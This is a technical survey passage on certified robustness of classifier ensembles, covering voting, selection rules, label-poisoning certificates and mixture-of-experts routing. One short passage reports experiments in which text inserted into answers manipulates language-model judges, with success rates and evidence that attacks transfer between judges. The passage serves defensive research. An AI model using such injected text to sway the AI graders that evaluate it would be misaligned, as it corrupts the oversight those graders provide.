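Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, use weighted voting. A decision stump is a simple classifier that compares one feature of the input with a threshold. Each voter in their committee is an ensemble of stumps with its own certified radius, and more reliable voters get larger weights. To certify the committee, they sort the voters by decreasing radius and add up their weights until the sum exceeds half of the total. The radius of the last voter added is the committee's certified radius, because within it all the voters counted keep their labels and together outweigh the rest. This requires that the sum include only voters for the winning label. With equal weights, the method again gives the k-th smallest radius.

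Suppose three voters for A have weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and radii 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The last two have a combined weight of 0.60, so they outvote the first even if it changes its vote. The certificate is therefore 0.5, the smaller of their two radii.

Horváth and colleagues train each new voter with extra emphasis on the examples the committee can't yet certify. For telling handwritten ones from fives, certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 0.8 was 96.3% for the committee and 91.6% for a single ensemble of independently trained stumps. For twos and sixes, it was 89.6% for both.

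### Voting with more than two classes

With more classes, voters who chose neither the winner nor a given rival can also affect the result by moving to that rival. Mangal and colleagues handle this with a rule for a fixed radius ε. Each component returns a label and states whether it has a certificate at that radius. The ensemble returns the label with the most votes, certified or not. It issues its own certificate only if, for every rival class j,

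certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for j

A voting ensemble can be certified from its components' certificates if those are sound. A certified component keeps its label throughout the ball around the input, so the winning label never has fewer votes than its certified ones. At worst, a rival label keeps its own certified votes and gains every uncertified vote, including those that the winner had at the original input. The winner therefore stays ahead throughout the ball if its certified votes outnumber each rival's certified votes plus all the uncertified votes. The same argument works with weights in place of counts.

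Suppose seven components vote, with four certified votes for A, one certified vote for B and two uncertified votes for C. The ensemble is certified because 4 > 2 + 1. If one of the votes for A loses its certificate, the condition becomes 3 > 3 + 1, which is false. Somewhere in the ball, all three uncertified votes might then go to B, which would lead by four votes to three.

To show that voting can help, Mangal and colleagues construct an example with 100 test images and three components. The first component is correct and certified on images 1–50, the second on images 26–75, and the third on images 1–25 and 51–75, so each component has a certified accuracy of 50%. On each of the first 75 images, two certified votes for the correct class outnumber the one remaining vote, so the ensemble's certified accuracy is 75%.

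No other arrangement of three such components does better. Together they have 150 correct certified votes, and each image needs two, so the ensemble can be certified on at most 75 images. Some arrangements do much worse. If all three components are certified on the same 25 images, and each is also certified on another 25 where the other two are not, each component is still certified on 50% of the images but the ensemble on only 25%. Components should therefore agree in pairs on as many images as possible, since a third certificate on the same image adds nothing.

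Real networks did not come close to this arrangement. Mangal and colleagues first tested networks that Wong and colleagues had trained for use in cascades, where each later network learns only from images that the earlier ones could not certify. They then trained three networks separately on the full training set. The table gives certified accuracy, where ε limits the change to each pixel value:

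| Training of the components | Test | Best single network | Equal votes | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a cascade | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| For a cascade | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 46.43% | 18.58% | 46.43% |
| Separately | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% |
| Separately | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |

The networks trained for a cascade are certified on nearly separate sets of images, so few images get enough certified votes. In both cases, the learned weights gave the first network more than 99% of the total, so that network alone decides the vote. Mangal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement with separately trained networks to the opposite problem, too much overlap between these sets. The last row contradicts their claim that learning the weights ensures a result no worse than the best component's. The method maximises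 a smooth substitute for certified accuracy on a sample of labelled images, which doesn't guarantee the best result on the test images.

### Voting compared with averaging

With two classes and an odd number of components, the majority label is the sign of the median signed margin, because the median is positive exactly when more than half of the margins are. Dividing each margin by its Lipschitz constant doesn't change its sign, and gives the signed radii ρᵢ used earlier for averages. The vote's certificate is the absolute value of the median ρᵢ, whereas the certificate for an average is the weighted mean of the ρᵢ.

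The median also gives the vote a continuous score. If moving from x to x′ changes every signed radius by at most d, the median changes by at most d too. This is because more than half of the values at x′ are at least the old median minus d, and more than half are at most the old median plus d. The median has Lipschitz constant 1, even though the vote count jumps.

The following scores all have Lipschitz constant 1, and positive scores are votes for A:

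| Scores | Guaranteed radius of the vote | Guaranteed radius of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.033 |
| 0.9, 0.01, −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

In the first row, the component that prefers B almost cancels the other two in the average, but it has only one vote. In the second row, the vote depends on a component with a score of only 0.01, while the score of 0.9 raises the average. Neither rule is always safer, even when judged by the true robust radii, because the guarantees are exact if the input is a single number and all three scores fall with slope 1 in the same direction.

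The two rules can also return different labels. With scores of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, voting returns A with a guaranteed radius of 0.1, and averaging returns B with a guaranteed radius of 0.23. Averaging is preferable if the large score is informative, because it takes the size of the margin into account. If the large score comes from a fragile component, voting limits the damage because each component has only one vote.

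### Whether one perturbation can change several votes

The vote certificate covers the case where the k most vulnerable voters all change their labels at the same input. Whether they can do so at the certified distance depends on the directions of their boundaries.

Suppose three components all vote for A, and each has a straight boundary at distance 1. The normal of a boundary is the direction perpendicular to it. Two voters must change to reverse the majority, so the certificate is the second-smallest radius, which is 1. If the normals are parallel and point the same way, a step of length 1 reaches all three boundaries at once, and the certificate is exact. If two normals form an angle θ, the nearest input at which both voters reach their boundaries is

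1/cos(θ/2)

away. For three normals in a plane, 120 degrees apart, this distance is 2 for every pair. The majority therefore changes only at distance 2, which is twice what the certificate guarantees.

Averaging the margins is even more robust than voting here. If each component's margin has slope 1, the three gradients cancel, so the average margin is 1 everywhere and no step changes the average's label. The vote reverses just past the point where two components' margins reach zero. At that point the third component's margin is 3, which keeps the average at 1.

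If N components have mutually perpendicular normals and all margins equal 1, the majority decision changes at distance √((N + 1)/2), compared with √N for the average. For three components, these distances are 1.41 and 1.73. As with averaging, the gain disappears if each component depends on a different coordinate and the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study how an attack on one model affects others. A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. For linear models, they prove that an attack of length η on a model with weight vector ŵ reduces the margin of another model w by

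η · ‖w‖ · cos(w, ŵ)

where the cosine is that of the angle between the two weight vectors. If w has length 1, the attack reduces its margin by the full η when the vectors are parallel and leaves it unchanged when they are perpendicular. At 120 degrees, the attack increases the margin by η/2. Models whose boundaries are parallel copies of one another therefore offer little protection, even if they disagree on many inputs between the boundaries.

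The theorem covers an attack designed for one model, but an attacker who knows about the vote can do better. If the three components have perpendicular normals, an attack on any one of them leaves the other two margins unchanged, yet a diagonal step of length 1.41 changes two votes. So the majority may be unsafe even if attacks don't transfer between components.

Hsu and colleagues attacked the best decision tree in a Rashomon set and tested the other trees on the altered data. Trees that disagreed with it more often on unaltered data tended to be more accurate under the attack. Their proposed defence is to replace a model after an attack, and they report that this remained feasible for decision trees when the attack targeted several models at once. They argue that such attacks are difficult because a single perturbation that fools many diverse models may not exist, and because finding one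 takes a lot of computation. If the search became faster, only the absence of such a perturbation would still protect a majority vote.

### Certifying the components jointly

Counting individual certificates does not account for the directions of the boundaries. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, instead analyse the components together. They consider averaging and two forms of voting. A unanimous ensemble returns a label only if all components agree, and a majority ensemble only if more than half agree. Both reject the input otherwise. They call a voting ensemble robust at an input if no permitted change makes it return a wrong class. This guarantee is weaker than a constant label, because an attacker may still be able to force a rejection.

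If the vote must be unanimous, one correct component with a certificate is enough to rule out a wrong decision, because the others can't reach unanimity without it. A majority vote is sure to be correct if more than half of the components are correct and certified. Both tests are sound but may miss robust inputs, because each component can be fooled by some perturbation even when no single perturbation fools enough of them to make the decision wrong.

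An average is easier to analyse jointly, because it is one large network and existing certification methods apply to it directly. Jonas and Evans prove that if the average is certified robust, the unanimous ensemble is robust too. If the total score of the correct class exceeds that of a rival at some input, at least one component must score the correct class higher than the rival there, so the components can't all output the rival. That component may differ from input to input, so the joint certificate can succeed even if no component has a certificate of its own.

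The result doesn't extend to majority voting. In the example with normals 120 degrees apart, averaging always gives A, but just beyond distance 2, two of the three components vote for B.

To test the approach, Jonas and Evans trained MNIST networks to specialise. Each network learned to resist changes to images of certain digits, and they compared the ensembles with a single network trained to protect all ten. The table gives their best ensemble of each size, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel:

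| Number of networks | Certified, averaging | Certified, unanimity | Unaltered images rejected under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | not applicable | not applicable |
| 2 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

The unanimity column understates robustness, because every image certified for the average is also robust under unanimity. The gain over the single network may come partly from size, since each component has that network's architecture and an ensemble of ten is ten times as large.

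For majorities of five networks, counting individual certificates certified almost no test images. This is expected, because the count needs three certified networks and each image has only about one that was trained to protect it. One of the five networks had certificates for 88.0% of the images of its own two digits but for only 16.7% of all test images. The result is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could change the majority's label.

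### When the attacker changes the training labels

Vote counting also applies to attacks on the training data. In label poisoning, an attacker changes some of the labels a classifier learns from. A certificate gives the number of label changes that are guaranteed not to alter the classifier's answer on a given test input. Levine and Feizi's method divides the training set into separate parts, trains one component on each, and takes a vote, so one changed label affects only one component.

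*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to certify such an ensemble. The older certificate treats components as black boxes and assumes that one changed label can switch any component's vote to any class. The number of label changes it certifies against is about half the difference in votes between the winner and the runner-up, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. The new white-box certificate uses the minimum number of label changes needed to switch each component to each other class.

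Suppose four of five components vote for A and one for B, and that turning A's voters would take 3, 8, 10 and 40 label changes. An attacker must turn two of these voters to change the ensemble's decision. The black-box certificate covers one label change, since two changes might be enough. The white-box certificate covers ten changes, since the smallest successful attack needs 3 + 8 = 11.

The numbers of label changes needed to flip the components add up because the components learn from separate data, so changing a label in one part of the data does not affect the other components. A perturbed input, however, goes to all of them. If 3, 8, 10 and 40 were robust radii, the certificate would therefore be the second-smallest number, 8, rather than the sum of the two smallest.

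With more than two classes, an attacker can switch a classifier's vote to a rival of the original winner or to a third class, and these switches can take different amounts of effort. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that it is enough to find the easiest way for any rival to overtake the original winner, without checking that the rival also beats every other class. If a third class finishes ahead of that rival, it has overtaken the winner too, so the search over all rivals already includes it. This reduces the problem to a standard one of choosing items to minimize a total, which a computer can solve efficiently.

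The main experiments used idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, for which close bounds on the required number of label changes can be calculated. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images were safe against at least 219 changes with ten components, compared with 173 with a thousand. The black-box certificate for ten components can never exceed five. On MNIST, half were safe against at least 356 changes with 12 components, compared with 82 with 1,200. These results are for strongly regularised components, meaning training penalised complicated solutions heavily. With weak regularisation, more components improved the certificates.

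The advantage of the white-box certificate disappears as the number of components grows, because a component trained on very few examples can change its vote after a single label change, as the black-box certificate assumes. Voting can also lower certified accuracy. In telling ones from sevens, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of label changes where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

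### Independent errors and shared errors

A common argument for majorities assumes that the voters make independent errors. If each of five voters is wrong with probability 0.3, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

The majority is then wrong on 16% of inputs, about half as often as each voter. The Condorcet jury theorem generalises this result. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows.

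Suppose five voters are each wrong on 30% of inputs. If they all make the same errors, the majority is also wrong on 30%, and voting doesn't help. Voting can even do worse than a single voter. Together the five cast 150 wrong votes per 100 inputs, and if 50 of those inputs get exactly three wrong votes each, the majority is wrong on all 50. If no input gets more than two, the majority is always right. The majority's error rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how the individual errors overlap.

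The theorem also implies that when each voter succeeds less than half the time, adding independent voters makes a majority of successes less likely. This may partly explain why equal votes reduced certified accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mangal and colleagues, where even the best network was both correct and certified on fewer than half of the images.

Even independent errors would not make an ensemble robust, because the 16% error rate applies to inputs that arise by chance, while an attacker chooses the input. Suppose every small change to an image had an independent 16% chance of fooling the majority. An attacker who tried 26 changes would have a 99% chance of finding one that worked. Real attacks search more efficiently by following the components' gradients towards inputs where several components err together. Robustness depends on whether an input that fools the majority exists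 within the permitted distance, however rare such inputs are overall.

Maloyan tested majority voting among language models used as judges to grade other models' answers. An attacker who controls an answer can add text intended to change the verdict. Attacks on Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. A committee of seven judges from different model families reduced this to 19.3%, and committees of five to seven reduced it by 47 to 55 percentage points.

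Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of the judges. He notes that the jury theorem can't explain it, because Gemma-3-4B doesn't meet the theorem's accuracy condition, and that a theorem about accuracy doesn't by itself establish robustness. He compares the committee with the most vulnerable open judge he tested, so the result doesn't show that the committee beats its best member. He found proprietary judges systematically less vulnerable than open ones, so replacing the weak judge with a better one might achieve part of the same reduction.

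The judges also appear to share weaknesses, since attacks made for one open model succeeded on another up to 62.6% of the time. An attacker who searched for text that works on four of the seven judges at once might therefore succeed more than 19.3% of the time.

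## Choosing one component for each input

A selection rule uses one component for each input, so the ensemble's label can change even where no component's label changes. This cannot happen with a vote.

The main example is the max-margin ensemble, which Yang and colleagues define as using the component with the largest margin at the input. The margin serves as a measure of confidence.

The idea goes back at least to *On Combining Classifiers* (1998), in which Kittler, Hatef and colleagues described a maximum rule, which returns the class that has the highest probability according to any component. With two classes, a component that gives its preferred class probability p has margin 2p − 1, so choosing the component with the highest probability is the same as choosing the one with the largest margin. They derived the maximum rule as an approximation to averaging that replaces a sum of probabilities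 with its largest term. In their experiments, averaging did better than the other rules.

The most confident component may also be a poor one. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers*, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) combined four classifiers, each using a different set of measurements of the same digits. The table gives error rates for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare an input with stored examples, and Gaussian classifiers, which fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class.

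| Components | Best component | Worst component | Averaging | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 3.7% | 27.0% | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour, one set of measurements rescaled | 3.7% | 17.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Gaussian | 5.2% | 20.7% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

In the first row, the maximum rule does almost as badly as the worst component, presumably because that component was often the most confident. With Gaussian components, the rule does better than the best component. These are error rates on unaltered images, so they don't measure how close the ensemble's decision boundary is to an input.

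### The two parts of the boundary

Suppose a selection ensemble's label changes at some input. If the rule uses the same component on both sides, the input lies on that component's own boundary. Otherwise the rule switches components there, and the two components give different labels. The ensemble's boundary therefore has two parts:

- pieces of the components' own boundaries, each in the region where the rule uses that component
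- the stretches of the switching surface where the two components disagree

Suppose a rule uses the earlier component with margin 1.5(x − 0.4) below x = 0.5 and the one with margin 1.5(x − 0.7) from there on. As x increases, the label changes from B to A at 0.4, back to B at 0.5, and to A again at 0.7. The changes at 0.4 and 0.7 occur where the margin of the component in use crosses zero. The change at 0.5 comes from switching components, whose margins there are 0.15 and −0.3. If the rule switched at 0.8 instead, the switch would not change the label, because both components predict A there. The only boundary would then be at 0.4, since the rule would still be using the first component at 0.7.

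A max-margin ensemble uses the component with the largest margin at each input. A component's margin is zero on its own decision boundary, so the ensemble uses a different component there unless every margin is zero. Nearly all of the ensemble's decision boundary therefore consists of inputs where two components are equally confident in different labels, and that confidence can be high.

### Two confident components that disagree

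Let two components have the signed margins

s₁(x) = 0.6 + 0.1x
s₂(x) = −0.6 + 0.1x

Both components have Lipschitz constant 0.1. The first has its boundary at x = −6 and the second at x = 6. The first has the larger absolute margin when x is positive, and the second when x is negative, so the max-margin ensemble switches between them at x = 0.

| Input | s₁ | s₂ | Ensemble's label | Ensemble's score | Average of s₁ and s₂ |
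|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.599 | −0.601 | B | −0.601 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.601 | −0.599 | A | 0.601 | 0.001 |

At x = 0.01, the ensemble uses the first component, which has a certified radius of 0.601/0.1 = 6.01. This certificate is valid for the component, but the ensemble's robust radius is 0.01, about 600 times smaller. If the margins are differences between probabilities, the ensemble goes from about 80% confidence in B to about 80% confidence in A over a distance of 0.02. A single classifier with Lipschitz constant 0.1 would take a distance of about 12 to change this much.

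The average of the two margins is 0.1x, which also changes sign at x = 0, so averaging and selection give the same label at every input. But only the average's score indicates how close the decision boundary is. At x = 0.01 this score is 0.001, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of 0.1 gives the true distance of 0.01.

### When selection and averaging agree

With two classes, the max-margin ensemble and an equally weighted average agree for any two components. If |s₁| is larger than |s₂|, the sum s₁ + s₂ has the same sign as s₁, which is the margin the max-margin ensemble uses. The same argument applies if |s₂| is larger. If |s₁| = |s₂|, either both components prefer the same class, so both rules choose it, or the sum is zero and both rules give a tie.

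Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them also gives the same labels when there are two classes and two classifiers. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (2001) proves this and shows that it is the only case where this holds.

With three components, selection and averaging can give different decisions. If the signed margins are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, the max-margin ensemble returns A. The average is about −0.03, so averaging returns B, as does a majority vote.

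They can also differ with two components if there are more than two classes:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Component 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.42 | 0.255 |

The first component has a margin of 0.15 and the second a margin of 0.02, so the max-margin ensemble returns the first component's label, A. Averaging returns B, which neither component ranks first. A selection rule cannot do this because it always returns the label that one of its components ranks first.

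For two classes and any number of components, a theorem by Yang and colleagues implies that the max-margin ensemble's label is the sign of

max sᵢ + min sᵢ

The signed margin furthest from zero must be either the highest or the lowest, so max-margin selection takes the sign of the sum of those two. This is also the sign of their midpoint, which is half the sum. Averaging takes the sign of the mean signed margin, and voting takes the sign of the median.

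The midpoint of the highest and lowest margins is continuous if the components' margins are. If every component has Lipschitz constant L, neither the highest nor the lowest margin can change faster than L, so the midpoint can't either. The label is therefore constant within distance |max sᵢ + min sᵢ|/(2L) of the input. For the margins 0.5, −0.3 and −0.3 with L = 1, this radius is 0.1. Reporting the midpoint instead of the chosen component's margin would remove the jump in the max-margin ensemble's score without changing any labels.

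The midpoint depends only on the two extreme components. If one component has a margin of 0.5 and another has −0.49, the guaranteed radius is 0.005, even if ten more components have margins of 0.4. Averaging all twelve margins instead gives a guaranteed radius of about 0.33.

### A certificate for selection

The midpoint formula covers only max-margin ensembles with two classes. There is also a certificate for any number of classes and any rule that picks the component with the highest confidence, however the rule measures confidence. Suppose it picks component 1 at input x, and that component has certified radius R₁. Let kⱼ be the confidence of component j at x, and Kⱼ the Lipschitz constant of that confidence. Component 1's lead over component j is k₁ − kⱼ. It shrinks by at most K₁ + Kⱼ per unit of distance, because one confidence can fall while the other rises. The rule therefore keeps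 using component 1 within distance

D = the smallest value of (k₁ − kⱼ)/(K₁ + Kⱼ) over all other components j

The distance from x to the switching surface is at least D. Within a distance min(R₁, D) of x, the ensemble uses component 1 and that component's label is constant, so the ensemble's label is constant too.

In the example at x = 0.01, the first component leads by 0.601 − 0.599 = 0.002, and the Lipschitz constants add up to 0.2, so D = 0.002/0.2 = 0.01. The certificate is the smaller of 6.01 and D, which is 0.01 and equals the true radius.

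In a max-margin ensemble, confidence is the margin, and D is never larger than the chosen component's basic certificate m/L, because the lead is at most the whole margin and the sum of the two Lipschitz constants is at least the chosen component's own. R₁ can be smaller than D if the rule uses a separate measure of confidence, as learned routers do.

Sun, Mao and Vechev prove a certificate of this form in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). Their method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent label. The best amount of noise differs between inputs, so a second classifier, also run on noisy copies, selects one of several noise levels. If the selected level is constant within one radius of the input, and the label at that level is constant within another, the final label is constant within the smaller radius. Both radii are estimated from random samples, so each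 has a small probability of being wrong. The probability that the combined certificate is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities, even if the errors are related.

The theorem does not restrict how the selection behaves outside the certified ball. Some earlier methods kept the noise level constant by storing regions around previous test inputs, so the result for one input depended on the inputs before it. Certifying the selection itself avoids this dependence but adds about 60% to the computation needed to classify an input. Sun and colleagues also use their method to choose among ready-made expert models.

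### Choosing the component with the largest certificate

It may seem safest to use the component with the largest certified radius at each input. Yang and colleagues analyse such a rule for components that each classify noisy copies of the input with the same amount of noise. Let rᵢ be component i's certified radius, with a negative sign if the component disagrees with the ensemble's label. They prove that the ensemble's label is constant within

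(max rᵢ + min rᵢ)/2

In the ±0.6 example, the signed radii at x = 0.01 are 6.01 and −5.99, and the formula again gives 0.01. If any component disagrees with the ensemble's label, the guaranteed radius is less than half of the best component's. The result, which Yang and colleagues call "a bit counter-intuitive", is the midpoint formula applied to signed radii. A small step can reduce the largest radius and increase the radius of a component that prefers another class.

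Taking the largest of several certified radii is valid if they all certify the same classifier. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) does this by applying several certification methods to one model. Each radius holds for that model, so the largest does too. In a selection ensemble, the radii certify different components, and none of them covers the rule that chooses between components.

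The same caution applies to other ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) uses a robustness measure to choose a classifier for each input and reports that this performs better than other selection methods, especially when some labels are corrupted. This is evidence that the measure helps find reliable components, but an ensemble that uses it still has a switching surface.

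### When switching is harmless

The certificate based on D is too cautious when the components agree. In the earlier example, the components have margins 0.5 + u and 0.5 + v, where u and v are displacements in perpendicular directions. At the starting input the margins are equal, so the input lies on the switching surface and D is zero. But both components prefer A everywhere within distance 0.5, so the ensemble returns A there whichever it uses. Its true robust radius is about 0.71, the same as for the average, because the two rules give the same labels.

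We can improve the certificate by considering only the components that the rule might use. For a given radius r, component j is a candidate if (k₁ − kⱼ)/(K₁ + Kⱼ) is less than r, which means the Lipschitz constants allow it to overtake component 1 within that distance. If component 1 and all the candidates have certificates for the same label at radius r, the ensemble's label is constant within r, even if the other components disagree.

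Suppose three components in a max-margin ensemble have signed margins 0.8, 0.7 and −0.2, all with Lipschitz constant 1:

| Component | Label | Certified radius | Distance within which it can't overtake component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | not applicable |
| 2 | A | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The simple certificate is 0.05, because the ensemble might switch to component 2 just beyond that distance. But component 2 also returns A up to distance 0.7. Only component 3 could change the ensemble's label, and it can't overtake component 1 within 0.3, so the improved certificate is 0.3.

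*CertMoE* (2026) uses a similar idea for language models that route text to a few of many experts. It computes a pool of experts and guarantees, with a stated probability, that no permitted change to the text brings in an expert from outside the pool. Certifying the model's answer also requires showing that every choice of experts from the pool leads to the same answer.

### Gradient conditions for two components

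The certificates so far have used only Lipschitz constants, which ignore the directions in which the margins fall. For a max-margin ensemble of two β-smooth components, Yang and colleagues prove conditions that take direction into account. Suppose the ensemble labels x correctly, and choose a rival class for each component (the two rivals may be the same). Let M be the sum of the two components' margins over their chosen rivals, and G the length of the sum of the margins' gradients.

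- Sufficient condition: if G ≤ M/r − 2βr for every choice of rivals, the label is constant within distance r of x.
- Necessary condition: if the label is constant within distance r of x, then G ≤ M/r + 2βr for every choice of rivals. This part also assumes that both components rank the correct class first or second throughout the ball.

With two classes, each component has only one possible rival. For two components with weight 1, the conditions are then the same as those of Theorem 1, as expected, because selection and averaging give the same labels. In the ±0.6 example, the margins are linear, so β = 0 and the two conditions coincide. At x = 0.01, M is 0.002 and G is 0.2, so the label is constant within distance r = 0.002/0.2 = 0.01.

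With more than two classes, the condition for selection is harder to satisfy because the components can have different runner-up classes. The two components in the earlier example scored classes A, B and C at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 for every pairwise margin, their average had a guaranteed radius of 0.25. For selection, we must add the first component's margin over B to the second's margin over C. The sum is 0.2 and can shrink at a rate of 2, so the guaranteed radius is 0.1. Selection doesn't benefit from disagreement about the runner-up as averaging does.

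Yang and colleagues leave ensembles of more than two components to future work, because their method approximates smooth functions and the maximum over several components is not smooth. But with two classes, the sufficient condition extends easily to more components. Suppose the ensemble uses component 1 at x and returns A, and that s₁ + sⱼ stays non-negative throughout a ball around x for every other component j. If a component prefers B at some point in the ball, its margin there is no larger than component 1's margin for A, so, ties aside, the ensemble still returns A. We can therefore test component 1 with each other component and keep the smallest radius.

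For signed margins of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.3, the first margin plus either of the others is 0.2. If all three margins are linear with slope 1, and the first gradient is perpendicular to the other two, the gradient of each sum has length 1.41. The guaranteed radius is then 0.2/1.41, or about 0.14, compared with 0.1 from the midpoint formula.

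## Routing in sparse mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small trained function called the router selects among parts of a single neural network, called experts. Many large language models use this design because only a few experts run at a time, so adding experts makes the model larger without adding much computation to each answer.

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a series of layers. Image models treat small patches of a picture as tokens. Some layers contain experts, and a router in each of these layers chooses among them separately for each token. Each expert outputs another vector rather than a label, so switching experts changes the model's label only if the difference persists through the later layers.

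### Top-k routing and the size of a jump

The most common way to choose experts is top-k routing. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as follows. Let x be the vector that enters the layer and Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i.

1. The router gives each expert a score zᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where the vector wᵢ and the number bᵢ are learned in training.
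2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It gives each kept expert the weight Gᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of exp(z) over the kept experts, so the weights add up to 1.
4. The layer outputs the weighted sum of the kept experts' outputs, Σ GᵢEᵢ(x).

As long as the same k experts stay in use, the output is continuous if the experts are. It can jump where the lowest-scoring kept expert i ties with the highest-scoring discarded expert j. At the tie, zᵢ = zⱼ, so replacing i by j leaves the sum S unchanged. Every other expert keeps its weight, and j gets exactly the weight that i had. The other terms cancel, and the output changes by

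Gᵢ(x) · (Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x))

For example, let k = 2 and suppose that three experts output signed margins of 0.2, 1 and −1. The router gives the first expert a score of 2 and the other two a score of 1 each. The first expert's weight is then 0.73, and the remaining 0.27 goes to whichever of the other two the router keeps. The layer outputs 0.42 if the router keeps the second expert and −0.12 if it keeps the third. This jump of 0.27 · 2 = 0.54 changes the label.

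The layer's output can jump when the lowest-scoring of the k kept experts ties with a discarded expert and the two swap places. The size of the jump is the swapped expert's weight at the tie times the difference between the two experts' outputs. If the model computes weights over only the kept experts, this weight is 1 when k = 1 and at most 1/k for larger k, because no other kept expert has a smaller weight. Some models compute the weights over all experts before discarding any. In those models the weight is at most 1/(k + 1), because at a tie k + 1 experts have at least that weight. Ties between two kept experts, or between two discarded ones, cause no jump.

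Because the scores are linear, we can calculate exactly how far x is from the nearest switch. The kept set is constant within distance

the smallest value of (zᵢ − zⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ over all kept experts i and discarded experts j

This is the selection certificate D with the exact slope of the lead in place of the sum of two Lipschitz constants. For example, if the closest pair has a score gap of 0.2 and ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ = 2, the router keeps the same experts within distance 0.1. This distance is measured at the vector entering the layer, and a small change to the original text or image may grow before reaching it. A jump in one layer can also move the vector across a routing tie in the next.

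### Lipschitz bounds for soft routing

If the router keeps every expert and only varies their weights, there are no jumps. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, analyse this soft routing. Let pᵢ(x) be the weight of expert i, computed from scores sᵢ·x as in step 3 but over all experts. Let fᵢ be the expert's output, Lᵢ its Lipschitz constant, and s̄ the weighted average of the vectors sᵢ. They prove that the slope of the whole mixture at x is at most

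Σ pᵢLᵢ + ‖Σ pᵢfᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)‖

The first term is the bound for an average with fixed weights. The second arises because the weights change with the input, and the gradient of pᵢ is pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄). This second term corresponds to the extra term Bai and colleagues found when they let the weight α depend on the input.

With two experts, s₁ − s̄ equals p₂(s₁ − s₂), and s₂ − s̄ equals −p₁(s₁ − s₂). The second term therefore simplifies to

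p₁p₂ · |f₁ − f₂| · ‖s₁ − s₂‖

The product p₁p₂ is largest when both weights are ½, where the routing term in the mixture's gradient has norm ¼|f₁ − f₂|‖s₁ − s₂‖. If two experts have constant outputs +1 and −1, and ‖s₁ − s₂‖ = 40, each expert has Lipschitz constant zero, but the mixture has slope ¼ · 2 · 40 = 20 at equal weights.

Multiplying both vectors sᵢ by ten leaves the tie where it was and makes the transition ten times as steep:

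| ‖s₁ − s₂‖ | Largest slope | Distance over which the output rises from −0.96 to 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

In the limit, the router gives all the weight to the expert with the higher score. This is top-1 routing, and the output jumps from −1 to 1 where the two scores are equal. Soft routing guarantees a continuous output, but how steeply that output can change depends on how large the router's vectors are and how much the experts disagree.

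The slope is steep only near the tie. In the first row of the table, it is about 0.004 at a distance of 0.25 from the tie. A global certificate still uses the largest slope. Since the margin in this example never exceeds 1, the certified radius m/L never exceeds 1/20 = 0.05, however far the input is from the tie. Local Lipschitz constants avoid most of this loss in certified radius.

Puigcerver and colleagues also compare the experts with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every input. Each expert learns from only part of the data, so its function may not need to be as steep as the dense model's. They prove this for linear experts when each input's expert is fixed in advance. For example, suppose the inputs for two experts lie in perpendicular subspaces, and the best-fitting experts have weight vectors of lengths 3 and 4. The best dense linear model's weight vector is the sum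 of these two, which has length 5. With E equally steep experts whose data lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, the dense model is √E times as steep as each expert.

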